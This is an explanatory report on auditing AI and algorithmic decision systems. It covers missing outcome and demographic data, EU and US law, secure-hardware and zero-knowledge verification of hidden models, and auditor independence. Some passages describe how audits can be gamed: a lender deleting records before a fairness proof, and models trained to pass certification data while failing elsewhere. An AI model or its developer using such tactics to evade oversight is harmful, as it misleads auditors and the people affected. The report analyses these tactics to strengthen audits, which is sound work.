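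A modest assumption can change that. If between 50 and 90 per cent of the rejected applicants in each group would have repaid, the rate is 26 to 38 per cent in the first group and 42 to 57 per cent in the second. These ranges don't overlap, so the second group did worse wherever the true rates fall within them. But this conclusion depends on the 50 and 90 per cent limits, and the auditor has to defend both.

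The auditor needs stronger assumptions to get a single figure. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) first assumes that outcomes are missing at random once the auditor accounts for the recorded details, so rejected applicants would have repaid as often as approved applicants with the same details. This fails if a loan officer noticed something but didn't record it. The paper also assumes overlap, meaning every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. If a lender automatically rejects everyone with a predicted risk above 10 per cent, there is no overlap above that cut-off, and the auditor can only extrapolate from safer borrowers.

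Lenders have long filled the gap by using approved applicants' repayments to predict how rejected applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), Crook and Banasik tested the assumption behind it in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions. Predictions from a model trained only on approved borrowers may also repeat the mistakes the auditor is looking for.

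Another approach uses disagreement between human decision-makers. Suppose one loan officer approves 90 per cent of applications and another approves 60 per cent. The lenient officer's files include people the stricter officer would have rejected, and show how many of them repaid. For this to work, the officers must receive similar applicants, ideally by random assignment. Even then, the method cannot show whether people the lenient officer rejected would have repaid. It does not work where one model makes every decision.

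Experts can also judge what would have happened, as in the cardiac arrest research. Their opinion then stands in for an outcome that nobody observed, and the researchers did not try to produce a single corrected set of outcomes for all patients. The lender could instead check whether rejected applicants repaid loans from other companies, though those loans may have had different terms.

The best evidence would come from an experiment: the lender approves a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. Random selection removes the need to assume that approved and rejected people are alike. However, the lender would lose money on some of the loans, and some borrowers would take on debts they could not repay. A hospital or a court could rarely justify such an experiment.

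### Guessing who belongs to which group

The simplest way to learn people's group membership is to ask them, but some will not answer, and those who refuse may differ from those who reply. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) argues that when demographic labels are missing, auditors can no longer tell who benefited and who was harmed. It compares results with and without the missing labels, and repeats the whole analysis with different random starting points because an apparent effect of missing data may be ordinary noise.

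In the United States, analysts often infer race from surnames and addresses with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines census figures using Bayes' rule:

P(race given surname and place) ∝ P(surname given race) × P(race given place)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the analyst computes the product for each race, then divides by the total to make the probabilities add to 1. Suppose a neighbourhood is 80 per cent White and 20 per cent Hispanic, and a surname is ten times as common among Hispanic people as among White people. The products are in the ratio 80 to 200, so a resident with that surname has a 71 per cent chance of being Hispanic. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), which concerns LinkedIn's members, gives a real example in which someone called Diaz in ZIP code 90403 has an 81 per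 cent chance of being Hispanic and a 13 per cent chance of being White.

The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within a racial group. This is less likely to hold when the groups are broad. McCartan and colleagues note, for example, that an Asian American called Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. The census also undercounts minority groups, and its surname files omit many of their rarer names, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024). Companies still use the method. After a settlement with the US government, Meta announced a version of it to reduce racial bias in advertising, according to *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023).

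McCartan and colleagues measured BISG's error on a million North Carolina voters who had stated their race when registering. The most likely race according to BISG was correct for 76 per cent of voters when the researchers located them only by county, and for 80 per cent when they used the census block. Both figures are only modestly better than the 71 per cent that would come from guessing "White" for everyone.

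They then used the probabilities to estimate how much more often Black voters registered as Democrats than White voters did. The true gap was 54.6 percentage points, but the most popular method gave an estimate of 24.1. That method weights each person by probability, so a voter with a 61 per cent chance of being Black counts as 0.61 of a Black voter.

The gap shrinks because the method gives identical probabilities to Black and White neighbours who share a surname. If a lender approves the White neighbours more often, the method counts part of their approvals towards the Black group. The estimate is sound only if race is unrelated to the decision after accounting for surname, address and other recorded details. That condition is more plausible when a manager reads applications on paper than when the manager meets the applicants.

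McCartan and colleagues' correction raised the estimate to 48.5 points. The correction rests on nearly the opposite assumption, that surnames do not predict the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place. Discrimination by name would violate this assumption, so an auditor should hesitate to use the correction on a CV-screening model that reads names.

Some auditors instead assign each person to the likeliest group. If the mistakes are unrelated to the decisions, the effect is easy to calculate:

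measured gap = true gap × (share of group 1 labels that are right + share of group 2 labels that are right − 1)

Suppose 80 per cent of the people with one label and 90 per cent of those with the other really belong to the group named. The measured gap is then the true gap multiplied by 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 7. The sample needed to detect the gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so it roughly doubles, from 385 people per group to about 790. A larger sample does not correct the underestimate. A system that selects 50 per cent of one group and 38 per cent of the other fails the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.76, but with these labels the ratio appears to be 0.83 and the system passes.

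Mistakes in real labels are often related to the decisions, and the resulting bias can go either way. A single accuracy figure also doesn't describe every comparison. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) tested inferred race on 30,162 census records and found about 30 times as much usable variation for the best-identified comparison as for the worst.

An auditor can avoid labelling individuals if another source gives totals for each group. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) shows how to find every combination of decisions and group membership that fits both the decision totals and the group totals, and then compute the fairness measure for each. For example, if a lender approves 900 of 1,000 applicants and 200 of the 1,000 belong to a minority, then at least half of the minority got loans, because only 100 applicants were rejected. If the lender had approved 500, the minority's approval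 rate could have been anything from zero to 100 per cent.

### What data-protection law allows

European law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. A company can therefore follow the ordinary data-protection rules when it compares its treatment of men and women, but it needs a special legal basis to compare treatment by ethnic origin.

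Article 4a of the EU AI Act allows organisations to use sensitive data to look for bias in AI systems. It took effect on 27 July 2026, when the amendments to the Act entered into force, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. The old provision covered only providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. The amendments extended it to deployers, the organisations that use such systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. These newly covered groups may use sensitive data only to look for bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and the extension does not require them to look for it.

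All of them must meet the same conditions. The company may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the task. It must restrict reuse of the sensitive data, secure it, limit and document access to it, and record why it was needed. The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An auditor who arrives a year later may therefore be unable to repeat the company's test.

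The ban on access by "other parties" has no exception for auditors. An auditor working on the company's premises and under its instructions is arguably not another party, but following those instructions would leave the auditor with little independence. The company could instead run the auditor's test itself and share only the totals for each group, but the auditor would then have to trust the company to run it properly. Inferring ethnic origin from surnames probably does not avoid the rules, because the result is still data about ethnic origin.

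Critics have attacked the extension on privacy grounds. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, concluded in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendments weaken or complicate the safeguards on sensitive data. The EU's data-protection authorities had asked in January for a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, National Law Review reported. The final text keeps the strict necessity test, but a very wide range of companies may rely on it.

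American law creates a different obstacle. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race but also bars many of them from collecting applicants' race, with exceptions such as mortgages. Employers have had more data, partly because the government required it. But the EEOC voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race and sex each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Those reports give totals for existing staff, so they could not show how a hiring system treated applicants. The EEOC has also proposed dropping the Guidelines' record-keeping duties, according to ASE, an employers' association. That proposal matters more for audits, because those duties require employers to keep the records needed to assess a selection procedure's impact.

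### Historical, live and synthetic data

Auditors usually test accuracy on historical records because the outcomes are already known. They must check that the developer did not train the model on the same records, since a model can do well on cases it has already seen and badly on new ones. Old records also reflect the conditions of their time, so loans from a year of low unemployment may be a poor guide to defaults in a recession. If the lender has since loosened its policy, the records also contain few people like its newest borrowers.

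Live data come from the system in use, with its current applicants, software and staff. They are the best source for current selection rates, and they can show whether loan officers override the model more often for one group than another. But an auditor who wants to know whether five-year loans were repaid may have to wait five years, and by then the lender will probably have replaced the model. The auditor can use early missed payments as a quicker substitute, though they do not always lead to default.

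Synthetic data are artificial records, so an auditor can create as many applicants from a small group as the test needs without exposing anyone's personal details. The auditor can also submit pairs of applications that differ only in the surname, and if the decision changes, the surname affected it. Even if the decision never changes, the system may still disadvantage a group through postcode or job history, which the paired test held constant. An auditor also can't measure the real approval gap with synthetic applicants, because whoever generated them determined their mix of incomes and debts and any repayment outcomes. A company that wants to measure its actual gap between ethnic groups in Europe therefore has a good argument that synthetic data are inadequate and that Article 4a allows it to use real data.

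## Giving access without exposing secrets or personal data

Companies limit auditors' access partly to protect their weights, trade secrets and customers' data, and these limits influence which audits take place. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews the literature on system-integration audits, which examine how an AI model works with the software, people and other systems around it. The review screened 4,259 documents and kept 58, of which nearly 75 per cent took an internal approach, in which the organisation audits its own system. The paper links this to access, since insiders already have the datasets and model parameters that an outsider would have to request. Sometimes the audited company lacks access too. In an audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca, outside partners had supplied training data and models, which limited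 what both the company and its auditors could examine.

The 75 per cent figure describes publications, not audits in practice. About two-thirds of the 58 documents propose an audit method instead of applying an existing one, and the literature search ended in November 2024.

Other fields give auditors more access than AI does. The Medical Device Single Audit Program, in which regulators in several countries rely on one audit of a manufacturer, gives the authorities full access to the audited systems. IT auditors get full access to material on operational processes and performance. Companies in both fields have trade secrets too, so Davis and colleagues conclude that AI should not be an exception. Their argument is convincing for documents and test results but weaker for model weights, because a thief who copies the weights has a working product, whereas one who copies a device maker's quality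 records still has to build the device.

### Companies' objections

Theft is the most serious objection to giving auditors access to a model's weights. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, warn that attackers, including states, could exploit a remote evaluation to steal or manipulate a model. But this risk only justifies refusing to hand over a copy, because a company can keep the weights on its own machines and let auditors run tests there.

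Trade secrets are harder to protect because they can leak through legitimate results. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators could work out parts of a model's architecture from the probabilities it returns, and that those who test a developer's safety filters learn how to get past them. Evaluators who work for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Confidentiality agreements and limits on what each auditor sees reduce these risks but can't remove them, because auditors remember what they learn.

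To protect customers' privacy, auditors can often collect less data or obscure sensitive details before storing it. If a test needs the full records, the company can use secure hardware or a cryptographic proof to run the test without showing the auditor the records.

Companies also worry about legal exposure. Giving customers' records to an outsider may break data-protection law, though keeping the records hidden from the auditor reduces that risk. An audit might also find discrimination, and a customer could then sue. No safeguard can prevent such a lawsuit without hiding the finding, so this worry is an objection to being audited at all.

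Audits also take staff time, and stricter safeguards take more, because someone has to set up the accounts and supervise the visits. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing a liaison to coordinate the work and following common standards so that the two sides spend less time negotiating terms. They think companies can probably manage both the security risks and the workload with methods from other industries.

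### Contracts, reading rooms and research interfaces

An outside audit can start with a confidentiality agreement and an engagement letter that sets the scope and rules. These deter leaks but can't undo them, so the company also limits what each auditor can reach. It can issue accounts that expire automatically, give each auditor access only to the files their task requires, and log which files they open.

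A company can let auditors read its most sensitive documents in a reading room on its premises, where it screens and escorts visitors and bans wireless connections on their devices. Other industries routinely use such rooms, according to Charnock and colleagues. Testing a model on site is harder than reading documents there, and in March 2025 Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". Supervision also has a drawback for the auditor, because an escort or an access log shows the company which documents the auditor finds suspicious.

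The auditors can also split into teams, with one examining the safety filters and another the training data, so that no single person could leak everything. But then nobody sees the whole system, and the auditors may miss faults that arise from how the parts interact. A lead auditor with full access could look for those faults, under stricter terms such as a ban on working for competitors for some years.

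An auditor can study a model's internal workings without holding a copy by using a research interface. The auditor writes a program, such as one that uses gradients to search for failures, and the company's servers run it on the model and return the results. Tlaie and Farrell call this "de facto white-box" access. The company still has to restrict the results, because a program that returned enough internal numbers could reveal much of the model. The auditor has to trust that the company ran the program on the right model and didn't alter the results.

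The company may want to remove parts of the auditor's report before it is published. A narrow redaction right limits the company to cutting the kinds of material listed in advance, such as personal data, working instructions for an attack, or details of the model's design. The published report should mark each cut and give its category, and the auditor should be free to say whether the missing material affects the conclusion. In a report on the credit model, the lender could then remove the list of variables the model uses, but not the approval rates of 60 and 42 per cent. If the contract lets the lender cut anything "confidential", the lender could remove the approval rates too.

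### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, which encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The chip also holds a signing key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used such an enclave to test a hidden model on hidden questions:

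1. The enclave starts a published program and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement containing that key and a fingerprint of the program, which is a short code calculated from its contents.
2. The company and the auditor each check the signature and the fingerprint. The company then sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions.
3. The program decrypts both inside the enclave, runs the test and outputs a single overall result.
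4. The chip signs a statement that links the result to fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions, and the program publishes it in a public log.

Customers can later use the model in another enclave, which signs each reply to show that it came from the model whose result was published.

The signature shows that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. Everyone still has to trust the chip's maker and firmware, and trust that the chip resists side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use. Researchers have broken into such enclaves before. Running the test on chips from several makers makes the result more trustworthy, because a cheat would have to defeat all of them, but a flaw in any one chip could expose the weights and the questions.

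The prototype tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit in the enclave's memory. Processing 100,000 tokens (fragments of text) cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). Much of the difference comes from using a general-purpose processor, which cost $2.61 even without the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on secure GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as normal.

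Compression matters more to the verdict than cost does. On a general-knowledge test, the compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of questions correctly, while the uncompressed one answered 58.9 per cent correctly. The enclave can certify that the compressed copy came from the original, but not that the two behave alike.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A company can also prove things about a hidden model using only mathematics. It first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the weights and a random number. Nobody can work out the weights from the code, and the company can't later find different weights that match it. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that a statement about the committed model is true without revealing anything else. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed using such proofs for hidden models'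 scores on accuracy, bias and safety tests.

To build a proof, the company's software breaks the model's calculation into many small statements, such as "this number is the product of those two", and commits to all the numbers. It then combines the statements using random multipliers that the company cannot choose. If any statement is false, the total almost certainly comes out wrong. Random masks keep the numbers secret.

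Such proofs used to be slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's method takes milliseconds, but each proof includes some of the model's weights.

Two systems from November 2026 handle much larger models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves every token of a reply but does not hide the weights, which would leak after roughly 20,000 proofs, so it suits models whose weights are already public. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which hides the weights and is meant to let a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. For smaller models, *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves a fairness measure calculated from the weights and summary information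 about the inputs, without using any particular set of records.

| System | What it establishes | Largest model tested | Weights hidden? | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits (secure hardware) | The score on an agreed test | 8 billion parameters, compressed | Yes | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens |
| FairZK | A fairness measure | 47 million parameters | Yes | 343 seconds per proof |
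| Sable | Every token of a reply | 32 billion parameters | No | 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve | By default, the one token that follows a text of 1,024 tokens | 400.7 billion parameters | Yes | About 111 tokens a second on one H100 GPU |

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve needs 70 to 95 times as much computing as running the model normally. That is a heavy burden for a service with millions of users but not for an audit. At the measured speed, proofs for 10,000 test questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about 26 hours on one GPU. By default, each proof covers only one token of the answer, which is enough for a multiple-choice question but not for an essay.

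These proofs remove the need to trust a chip maker, but users still have to trust standard cryptographic assumptions and the software. Anthropic's team used a proof checker to verify FlashProve's protocol, but only tested the software that runs it.

The proofs also apply to a version of the model altered to calculate with whole numbers. Solberg reports that Sable's version chooses the same next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions, while FlashProve's differs from its original at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. Unless customers also get the whole-number version, the proof covers a model they don't use. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids this by checking random samples of the calculation the provider actually ran. With the default settings, however, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass.

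Proofs about how a company trained its model are at an earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports tests on models with up to 13 billion parameters.

### A hidden credit model and hidden customer records

Suppose an auditor wants to compare a lender's approval rates for two ethnic groups, but the lender will not reveal its model or its customers' records. The two could follow the procedure in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024). The lender cryptographically commits to the model's weights and to last year's 10,000 applications. The auditor then sends a program that runs the model on every application and calculates each group's approval rate. The lender runs the program and publishes the two rates with a zero-knowledge proof that they are correct.

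| Party | What it learns | What stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | The auditor's test and the result | Nothing, since it already holds the model and the records |
| Auditor | The two approval rates, and that the committed model and records produced them | The weights and every applicant's record |
| Applicants and the public | The same rates, with a proof that they can check | The weights and other people's records |

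The program should not report rates for very small groups, because the approval rate of a group with one member reveals that person's decision.

This arrangement makes it easier to comply with the European ban on giving other parties access to sensitive data, because the auditor can rely on the lender's arithmetic without seeing the records. However, the proof can't show that the records are complete or that the ethnic-origin labels are right.

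A dishonest lender could exploit this. Suppose 8,000 applicants belong to the first group and 2,000 to the second. The lender approved 4,800 of the first group, or 60 per cent, and 840 of the second, or 42 per cent. Before committing to the records, it deletes 600 of the second group's 1,160 rejected applications. The second group now has 840 approvals out of 1,400, which is also 60 per cent. The lender can produce a valid proof that both groups have the same approval rate, although the true selection-rate ratio is 0.70.

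The auditor therefore needs evidence about the records from outside the lender. In *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024), customers send the auditor commitments to their queries, so the company cannot change the queries before the audit. If every applicant did this, the auditor would also notice the 600 missing applications. Otherwise, the auditor could compare the number of records with an outside count, such as the number of enquiries the lender made to a credit bureau.

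*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a company that knows the audit data when it builds a model can design its training data so that the model passes the audit and fails elsewhere, even if the audit data are complete and genuine. One such model scored over 99 per cent on the audit data and under 30 per cent on fresh samples from the same source, although the cryptography worked as intended. Six of nine published schemes for certifying models were at least partly vulnerable.

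Luck and colleagues recommend that auditors use test data independent of both the model and its training data, and they warn against reusing it. The lender already has last year's applications and may have tuned its model to them. A proof that uses those applications can show how the model treats last year's applicants, but it is poor evidence of how the model will treat next year's. To test that, the auditor should have the lender commit to the model now and test it on applications that arrive later. The lender would also have to prove that the committed model made each new decision. Otherwise, it could pass the audit with one model and use another.

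### Legal protection for outside testers

All of these safeguards apply to audits that the company has agreed to. Researchers who test a system without an agreement risk legal claims for infringing copyright or breaking the terms of service, for example by scraping a website. In 2021 the Supreme Court interpreted the main US computer-crime law in a way that may make scraping less risky. But NTIA reported in March 2024 that the decision had not fully removed independent researchers' fears.

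Several organisations that responded to NTIA's consultation proposed a safe harbour, a rule that would protect researchers who study AI risks from intellectual property claims, among others. The protection could depend on testers acting in good faith, for instance by taking no more data than they need and telling the company about dangerous faults before publishing them. Companies could promise not to sue such testers, but that would not stop a claim from someone else who owns the copyright in the data, so full protection would need legislation. Even then, a company could close a tester's account unless the law forbade that too. EU law goes further for the largest online platforms by giving researchers a right to some of the platforms' data.

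NTIA also says researchers need vetting before they get access to certain components of a system, because of the risks to security and privacy. If the company does the vetting, it can turn away the researchers most likely to criticise it.

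## Independence: who chooses, pays and approves the auditor

A company that vets its own testers or hires its own auditor can pick lenient ones. To prevent this, laws and contracts usually require the auditor to be "independent". The word covers four separate conditions, and an auditor can meet some but not others.

### What independence requires

The auditor should have no financial stake in the result. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends excluding anyone who owns shares in the auditee or whose immediate family does, and barring auditors from selling the auditee advice on fixing the faults they find. Rules on independence, such as the one in New York City's law on hiring software, focus on financial and business ties. But an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year also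 has a financial stake, and that one is much harder to remove.

The auditor should also control the scope. Otherwise, the lender could hire a scrupulous auditor but ask only about applications that reached the model, which would leave out everyone its website had already turned away. Kalkar and colleagues want the auditor to record a plan before testing starts, stating the question, the version of the system, the people affected, the methods and the evidence needed. The auditor would have to justify any later change.

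If the audited company controls publication, it can commission three audits and release only the most flattering one. Kalkar and colleagues propose that every evaluation produce a public statement of its scope, overall result and limitations, while the full report goes only to the company and an overseer.

Auditors should not rely solely on evidence from the auditee. Michigan's state auditor had no commercial reason to be lenient with the state's unemployment insurance agency, which used an algorithmic system. But the agency relied on an outside developer for the system's data and failed to supply credible, complete and timely records, which delayed later audits. Kalkar and colleagues, who recount the case, argue that "insufficient evidence" should be a valid audit result, so that a company gains nothing by withholding records.

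### Why auditors may favour the companies that pay them

When a company chooses and pays its auditor, an auditor who reports a serious fault may lose the next contract to a more lenient competitor. An audit involves many judgement calls, such as which test to run and whether a gap is large enough to report, and the auditor can settle each one in the client's favour without lying. Competition on price makes this worse, because if both sides already know what the report will conclude, the firm that skips the measurements can charge the least.

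Kalkar and colleagues give the example of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. The crisis had many causes, so it is weak evidence about any one of them. A study of two agencies that rated the same companies gives more direct evidence. Companies paid one agency and investors paid the other, and the two agencies' ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

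The main counterargument is that auditors need a good reputation. If readers distrust a lenient auditor's reports, a company that wants to convince investors should pay more for a strict auditor. This works only if readers can tell which auditors are strict and the company cares whether readers trust its audit. A company that buys an audit only because the law requires it has little reason to pay extra for credibility.

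### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of the argument comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit yearly audits to the state regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases.

The system had strict safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

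Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
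3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

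Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might. The table compares the two systems at that point. "Just under the limit" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| All readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
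| Airborne particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particle readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors overstated compliance by 29 percentage points. The new system cut this to about 5 points. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants in the new system. The reform therefore changed how firms behaved and did not just attract more honest ones.

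About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

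The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

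The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests they helped, but the researchers did not randomise the bonuses separately. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. In 2015 the regulator extended random assignment across the state, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment. Software now picks the auditor, and the plant pays a fixed fee.

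### What carries over to AI

The lesson about incentives probably applies to AI audits too, because companies that choose and pay their auditors create the same conflict of interest. The Gujarat auditors reported more honestly once someone other than the audited company chose, paid and checked them. The experiment also suggests that certification, rotation and the threat of expulsion achieve little if nobody repeats the auditors' measurements.

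Back-checks would work for some AI audits. A second auditor with the lender's records should get the same selection-rate ratio of 0.70 as the first, just as a second team can measure the particles from the same chimney. But two competent teams may disagree about whether a chatbot would give someone useful help with a weapon, and there may be no accepted measurement to settle it. An overseer could still pay a second team to repeat some tests on the same version of the model, with the same access. Agreement would show that the method gives consistent results, though both teams could be wrong. Paying auditors a bonus for agreeing would tempt them to report the expected answer.

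Random assignment is easier when auditors are interchangeable. In the experiment's first year, 42 firms audited the plants by a standard procedure, and each visit took about a day. But an AI auditor may need weeks to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive.

The punishment of polluters matters here too. Accurate AI audits may change little unless a regulator, a court or customers act on the results.

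### Ways to choose and pay auditors

In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly. Other arrangements exist, though some of the examples below come from outside auditing.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee pays | The auditee | The auditee | Company accounts; the EU's yearly audits of large online platforms |
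| Regulator orders a review | The regulator or the auditee | The auditee | "Skilled person" reviews of British financial firms |
| Random draw | Software | The auditee, at a fixed cost | Gujarat since 2015 |
| Common fund | The fund's administrator | Companies, through a compulsory levy | Proposed by Kalkar and colleagues |
| Insurer pays | The insurer | The insurer, which recovers the cost through premiums | No established AI scheme |
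| Regulator examines | The regulator | Taxpayers or industry fees | US reviews of new drugs |

Letting a company choose and pay its own auditor is quick and needs no new institution. The company can look for an auditor who understands its technology, but it can also look for a lenient one. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026, under which six AI companies agreed to hire outside auditors, leaves this conflict of interest in place.

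Kalkar and colleagues propose paying auditors from a common fund instead. Companies would pay a compulsory fee on a sliding scale, and an administrator governed separately from the companies and auditors would assign the work. Auditors would bid by submitting their test plans. The administrator would first reject technically inadequate bids, then compare the prices of the rest. It would pay auditors as they completed each stage, whatever their verdict, and keep a reserve for repeating tests. A company could object to an auditor who had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not pick a replacement.

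Such a fund would need legislation, and its administrator would be an obvious target for lobbying. The companies would still hold most of the evidence, so auditors would also need rights of access to it. Kalkar and Chowdhury have an interest in the proposal because they work at Humane Intelligence, an AI evaluation company that could bid for the work.

The proposal borrows from American financial auditing but goes further. Listed companies pay a compulsory fee to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees their auditors, but they still choose and pay the auditors themselves. A voluntary fund would be easier to set up, but it would depend on the companies' goodwill. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on its platforms, yet the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

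An insurer that covers an AI company's liability loses money if an audit misses a costly fault, so it has an incentive to want a strict auditor. But it only has this incentive for losses it would have to pay. Loan applicants who never learn why they were rejected rarely sue, and an insurer can exclude the worst disasters from the policy. The insurer may also keep the audit private. Kalkar and colleagues include insurers among the users of audit findings but do not propose that they pay for audits.

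A regulator that examines systems itself has no client to lose and may be able to compel access. But it may struggle to match private salaries, and a change of government can alter its priorities or budget. Industry fees can reduce the cost to taxpayers, as they have for American drug reviews since 1992. Drug companies still run the clinical trials that the regulator reviews, so they control most of the evidence.

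### California's two laws on AI auditors

Governments can also control who may call themselves an auditor. On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 813, which creates an official designation for auditors with proven expertise, and AB 1405, which creates a compulsory register.

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies that assess the risks of AI systems. The agency must consider an applicant's expertise, staff, conflicts of interest and freedom from the assessed company's control. It must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may take payment from the company it assesses at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends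 on the result.

SB 813 does not require any developer to be assessed. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an earlier draft gave developers a strong incentive to volunteer. If someone sued over harm from a certified AI system, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant to such a case but not conclusive.

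AB 1405 is compulsory, but for auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in California without registering. An audit is covered if it examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. The law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets these conditions, among others:

- Auditors may not have interests or relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, though a reasonable audit fee does not count as one.
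- They may not audit their own work.
- They may not seek or accept a job with the auditee during the audit.
- Someone who worked for the auditee on the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before auditing it.
- The report must list material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received.

An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the auditee for 12 months after the audit. The final version dropped that restriction, so an auditor can apply for a job with the auditee immediately after giving it a favourable report. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's own standards count as meeting the law's independence rules.

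Both laws deal mainly with financial and business ties. Neither stops a company from choosing its own auditor or requires anyone to publish the results. Under AB 1405 the auditor must give the report to the auditee, and IVOs' yearly reports to the state cover their methods and funding but not their findings. Registration does not prove an auditor's quality, because auditors describe their own procedures and the state expressly does not endorse them. The agency may investigate and remove an auditor after a complaint, but the law does not require it to check a sample of audits. Gujarat's old system had a similar weakness.

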